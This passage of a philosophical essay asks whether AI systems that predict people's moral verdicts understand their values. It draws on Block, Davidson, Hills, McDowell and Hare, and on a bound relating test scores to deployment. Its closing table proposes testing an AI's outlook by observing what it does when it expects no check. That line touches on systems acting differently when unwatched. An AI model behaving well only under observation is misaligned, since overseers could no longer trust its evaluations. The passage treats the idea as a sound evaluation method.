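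Asking people for verdicts may create the values that a predictor then detects. In one of Dennett's examples, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer had no number in mind, but after naming one, cares about getting exactly that many. Similarly, a resident with no firm view about the footbridge may form one when a survey asks for a yes or a no.

### A machine that looks up its answers

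In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block discusses the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If this view is right, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one is intelligent. To support it, Block imagines a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which one speaker comes across as sensible. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person for an hour, but few people would say it understood the conversation.

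A moral version would be a table that lists every situation anyone could describe in 100 words, with the resident's verdict next to each. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table could need 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, rows, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the table existed, it would perfectly predict the resident's verdicts on these situations, although nothing in it would represent the resident's concern about injuries.

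One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. This doesn't refute Block, who needs the machine to be possible only in principle, but it matters for real systems. A system that predicts verdicts well on a wide range of new situations can't have stored them all, so it must rely on regularities that many situations share. Those regularities may have little to do with the resident's values. Another reply is that whoever filled in the table must have known the resident's verdicts, so any understanding involved was that person's, not the machine's.

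*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. One could develop this idea by asking the machine whether it is raining. It can be right only by luck, because someone wrote all its answers in advance. This reply is less effective against a machine whose table also lists every possible camera input.

Dennett's theory also allows for a difference between simple and complex systems. A thermostat has states we can loosely call beliefs about a room's temperature, but the same states could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if the thermostat were attached to other equipment. If engineers gave it a camera to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it could be put to far fewer other uses, and far fewer interpretations of its states would make sense.

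A system that outputs only "wrong" or "acceptable" is closer to the simple thermostat. Its outputs could equally well be forecasts of what people condemn, what they punish or what they say to look respectable. Fewer interpretations fit a system that also advises the resident, asks about their reasons and changes its advice when a reason no longer applies.

The giant table would pose a practical problem for the town. To learn why the resident objects to closing the bridge, officials would have to look up many related situations and interpret the verdicts themselves, so the table would give them only evidence from which to understand the resident.

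### The idea of a mistake

Davidson argues that to think, something must have the idea of a difference between how things seem and how they are, which neither the table nor the thermostat has. In "The Problem of Objectivity", a 1994 lecture, he imagines a robot built to survive in hostile country. It can move about, learn, and distinguish many kinds of stimuli, and it can make mistakes from its designers' point of view. Davidson denies that it thinks, because it has no idea of that difference.

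On his view, a creature has a concept only if it can make judgments with it and grasp that those judgments may be false. For example, someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none will be surprised to learn that the belief was false. Telling things apart is not enough, or we would have to say that sunflowers have the concepts of day and night. Likewise, an earthworm that eats poison hasn't mistaken it for food, because the poison simply caused the worm to eat.

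By this standard, a system that has only learned to output "wrong" where its raters said "wrong" may have no concept of wrongness. Training corrects only its failures to match the raters. But a person with the concept can think that everyone, themselves included, was wrong about something, such as child labour. To understand the footbridge resident, a system needs the related idea that the resident's verdict may be mistaken by the resident's own standards.

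Davidson presents this partly as a decision about how to use the word "concept", and other philosophers use it more broadly. Dennett is willing to say that a clam believes it is in danger. It is also unclear how much the condition requires beyond behaviour. Someone who grasps that they may be wrong will check doubtful cases, and when they find they have misread a situation, they will show surprise and withdraw their verdict. Davidson allows that people may not be able to put this awareness into words, so even with people, an observer has to rely mostly on such behaviour.

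Current language models show some of these signs. They can withdraw a verdict when a user points out a misreading, and they can discuss whether a whole society was wrong about slavery. A defender of Davidson can answer that the models only reproduce what people write after realizing they were wrong. The defender can also repeat Davidson's objection that typed answers don't show that a machine means anything by them.

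### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

Someone can know that an act is wrong without understanding why, as when they believe plagiarism is wrong only because a reliable friend told them so. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why it can seem odd to take someone's word on moral matters. One possible reason is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments. A verdict predictor is, at best, like the reliable friend, because it gives people answers without helping them see the reasons.

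Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. People who understand this can follow someone else's explanation of why plagiarism is wrong and give one in their own words. If they learn that an act is a form of stealing, they can conclude that it is probably wrong. They can also draw similar conclusions from similar reasons, for example about a builder who copies a rival's plans.

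People show all these abilities in what they say, so a system that predicted enough of what they say would show them too. A system that could predict everything a good ethics teacher would say about plagiarism could produce the teacher's explanations, objections to bad explanations and conclusions about new cases. A system that outputs only verdicts could show at most the ability to reach the right conclusions.

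However, a system can predict an explanation accurately without giving a good one. If the resident has a muddled idea of why plagiarism is wrong, an accurate forecast of their explanation will be muddled too. A system that relied on forecasts to explain things would have to know whose explanations to trust, and it could predict what each person will say without knowing that.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defends the simpler view that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. It argues that Hills's account is too narrow and, among other things, can't explain why first-hand experience is important. For example, someone who remembers being lonely may see at once that it is unkind to leave out a new neighbour, even if they can't explain why. Experience may matter because it helps people recognise when an act is unkind, in which case tests on new cases could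 show whether a system without experience does worse. But if experience is itself part of understanding, a system could judge every case correctly and still lack understanding. On either view, being able to predict which acts people will call wrong isn't the same as knowing which acts are wrong.

People may also fail to gain understanding from a system that predicts well. Philosophers of science have debated this problem for models too complicated for anyone to follow. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand something only if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose implications they can roughly see without an exact calculation. The footbridge formula is intelligible in this sense, because anyone can see from it that the resident will be more willing to close the bridge if they think a collapse is more likely. A neural network with billions of parameters might predict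 the resident's verdicts better without giving officials any such insight.

Emily Sullivan argues that how well a model helps people understand something depends mainly on how much evidence connects the model to it, not on how complex the model is. Doctors can gain some understanding from an opaque model that detects skin cancer, because other research has already linked the appearance of moles to the disease. Much less evidence supports an opaque model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs, so it explains little even if its predictions are often right. If Sullivan is right, an opaque verdict predictor could help people understand the resident, provided independent evidence showed that it relied on the features that matter to the resident.

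### Could an outsider apply the concept?

Concepts such as kind, tactful, selfish and cruel seem to describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls them "thick", in contrast to "thin" concepts such as right and bad. The philosopher John McDowell argued that an outsider could not predict how a community would apply some thick concepts without trying to grasp the community's outlook.

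McDowell (1979) begins his argument in *Virtue and Reason* with kindness. A kind person is sensitive to other people's feelings but can also tell when someone's rights matter more. If a friend is in trouble on the night of a party, a kind person may see the friend's trouble as what matters and skip the party. McDowell thinks nobody could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the rules, a case would arise in which following them mechanically seemed wrong, even if that person hadn't changed their mind about anything.

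McDowell supports this with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who is told to "Add 2" writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is the same thing as before. No finite record of correct answers could rule this out in advance. McDowell thinks we can still be confident in each other's arithmetic, but that this confidence rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. We can't assume that an AI system shares these responses, so our confidence that it will continue as we would needs another basis, such as tests on very different cases.

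In a 1981 paper, McDowell turned this into an argument about prediction. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs it as an objection to non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements mainly express attitudes such as approval. Some non-cognitivists split the meaning of "courageous" into a neutral description and approval of whatever fits it. If they are right, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict which new acts people would call courageous "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration." McDowell doubts that this is always possible. He thinks the outsider may have to try to understand the admiration, but doesn't have to share it.

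In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom defends McDowell with an example. Suppose an outsider thinks that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. Someone trying to read in a room of crying babies might show both by slapping each baby, but nobody would call this courageous. The outsider could add that the act must not be foolish or cruel, but "foolish" and "cruel" are evaluative terms too.

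People will call someone courageous for running across the cracked footbridge in a storm to reach a child, and foolish for doing it to rescue a hat. If the person does it to save their dead mother's letters, whether that is courageous or foolish depends on whether the letters are worth the risk. An outsider who doesn't know how the townspeople think about such things will have trouble predicting what they will say.

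The philosopher R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, replied that a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness can still recognise the qualities that people call kind and predict that they will use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg points out that Hare's reply assumes a neutral description can capture the similarity, which McDowell questions.

Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, gave a different reply. He accepted that an outsider might be unable to predict how people use some words. The things people find funny, for instance, may have nothing in common apart from people's reaction to them. But he denied that this is a problem for non-cognitivism, because people can apply a word consistently without responding to the same natural feature every time. They need to worry only when they react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. He also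 thought that many moral words follow a descriptive pattern, which makes them easier to teach. For example, people usually call someone courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others.

### What accurate predictors show about the dispute

The success of verdict predictors seems to support Hare, since Delphi predicted most everyday verdicts well and presumably never admired anyone. However, such systems have learned from novels, eulogies and arguments about whether a soldier was brave or reckless, in which people explain what they admire and why, so they are not the outsiders McDowell had in mind. He could say that they succeed because they have learned something about the outlook behind the words.

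Their success doesn't show that courageous acts share a simple descriptive feature either. Blomberg cites an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that neural networks might learn to apply a concept even if no such feature exists. In a sense, a trained network is itself a description of when to output "courageous", but a network with billions of parameters is very different from a description an outsider could learn. This fits Blackburn's position fairly well, since he accepted that some words apply to things with no unifying feature and denied that consistency requires one. But it doesn't show he is right about what moral statements express.

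Neutral descriptions seem unable to capture what evaluative words apply to. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the causes of this are not specific to evaluation. If so, a system's success or failure with the word "courageous" would tell us even less about the nature of value.

When Schröder and colleagues changed "to shame him" to "to shave him", the predictors' ratings stayed too close to those for the original wording. Dancy, whom Croom quotes, expected a similar problem for outsiders who missed a concept's evaluative point and relied only on descriptive similarities. A better experiment would compare a model trained on ordinary writing with one trained on neutral descriptions of acts, labelled by whether people called them courageous. Provided both had enough data, Hare's view would be supported if the second model did as well as the first on truly unfamiliar acts, and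 McDowell's if it did much worse.

Correctly predicting verdicts on new cases is better evidence of understanding if McDowell is right than if Hare is. On McDowell's view, a system that relies on neutral descriptions will eventually misapply some thick concepts, so success on a wide range of new cases suggests that the system has some grasp of people's outlook. On Hare's view, a system could succeed without any idea of why people admire courage. Dennett's Martians would be an exception even on McDowell's view, because they could predict from physics alone when people would say "courageous".

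### Principles and judgment

Developers sometimes give AI systems a list of principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such principles often don't determine what to do in a particular case. The argument comes from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, and is close to McDowell's point about rules.

Razeghi relies on a study by Buyl and colleagues, who looked at data in which annotators had chosen the better of two answers. Sometimes all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, but in a large part of the data the principles conflicted or none favoured either answer. Suppose the town's system has to keep residents safe and respect their wishes. Both principles favour mending a loose plank on the footbridge. They conflict if residents want to keep a dangerous bridge open, and neither helps much in choosing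 a colour for the railings.

When principles conflict, the annotator has to decide which matters more. The data record only the chosen answer, and two annotators may choose the same answer for different reasons. A full predictor could forecast every annotator's choice in every case. Razeghi's argument shows that these choices don't follow from the principles, but it doesn't show that they are unpredictable.

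Tests with ready-made answers can also miss how a system applies its principles when it writes its own. For example, it may ask a question, refuse or suggest a compromise. Suppose each answer gets a penalty from 0, for a good answer, to *L*, for the worst possible one. Then

|average penalty in use − average penalty in the test| ≤ *L* × TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the system's own answers differ from those in the test. Razeghi gives a looser limit of twice this size. If 30 percent of the system's own answers are clarifying questions and the test contains none, TV is at least 0.3. The average penalty could then be 0 in the test and 0.3*L* in use. A good score for judging other people's answers is therefore limited evidence that a system will apply the same principles well in its own answers.

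"Understanding" someone's values can mean at least four things, which require different tests.

| What "understand" may require | How to test it | What perfect prediction leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching verdicts | Compare the system's forecasts with people's verdicts on unfamiliar cases | Nothing |
| Attributing the right values | Ask the system why the person gave a verdict and what would change it, then check with new evidence | Which of the remaining readings is right |
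| Grasping reasons | Ask for explanations, include some bad ones for it to reject, and change the reasons to see whether its verdict changes | Whose explanations are good |
| Sharing the outlook | Observe what the system does when it can choose its own actions and has no reason to expect a check | Whether it cares about what it predicts |
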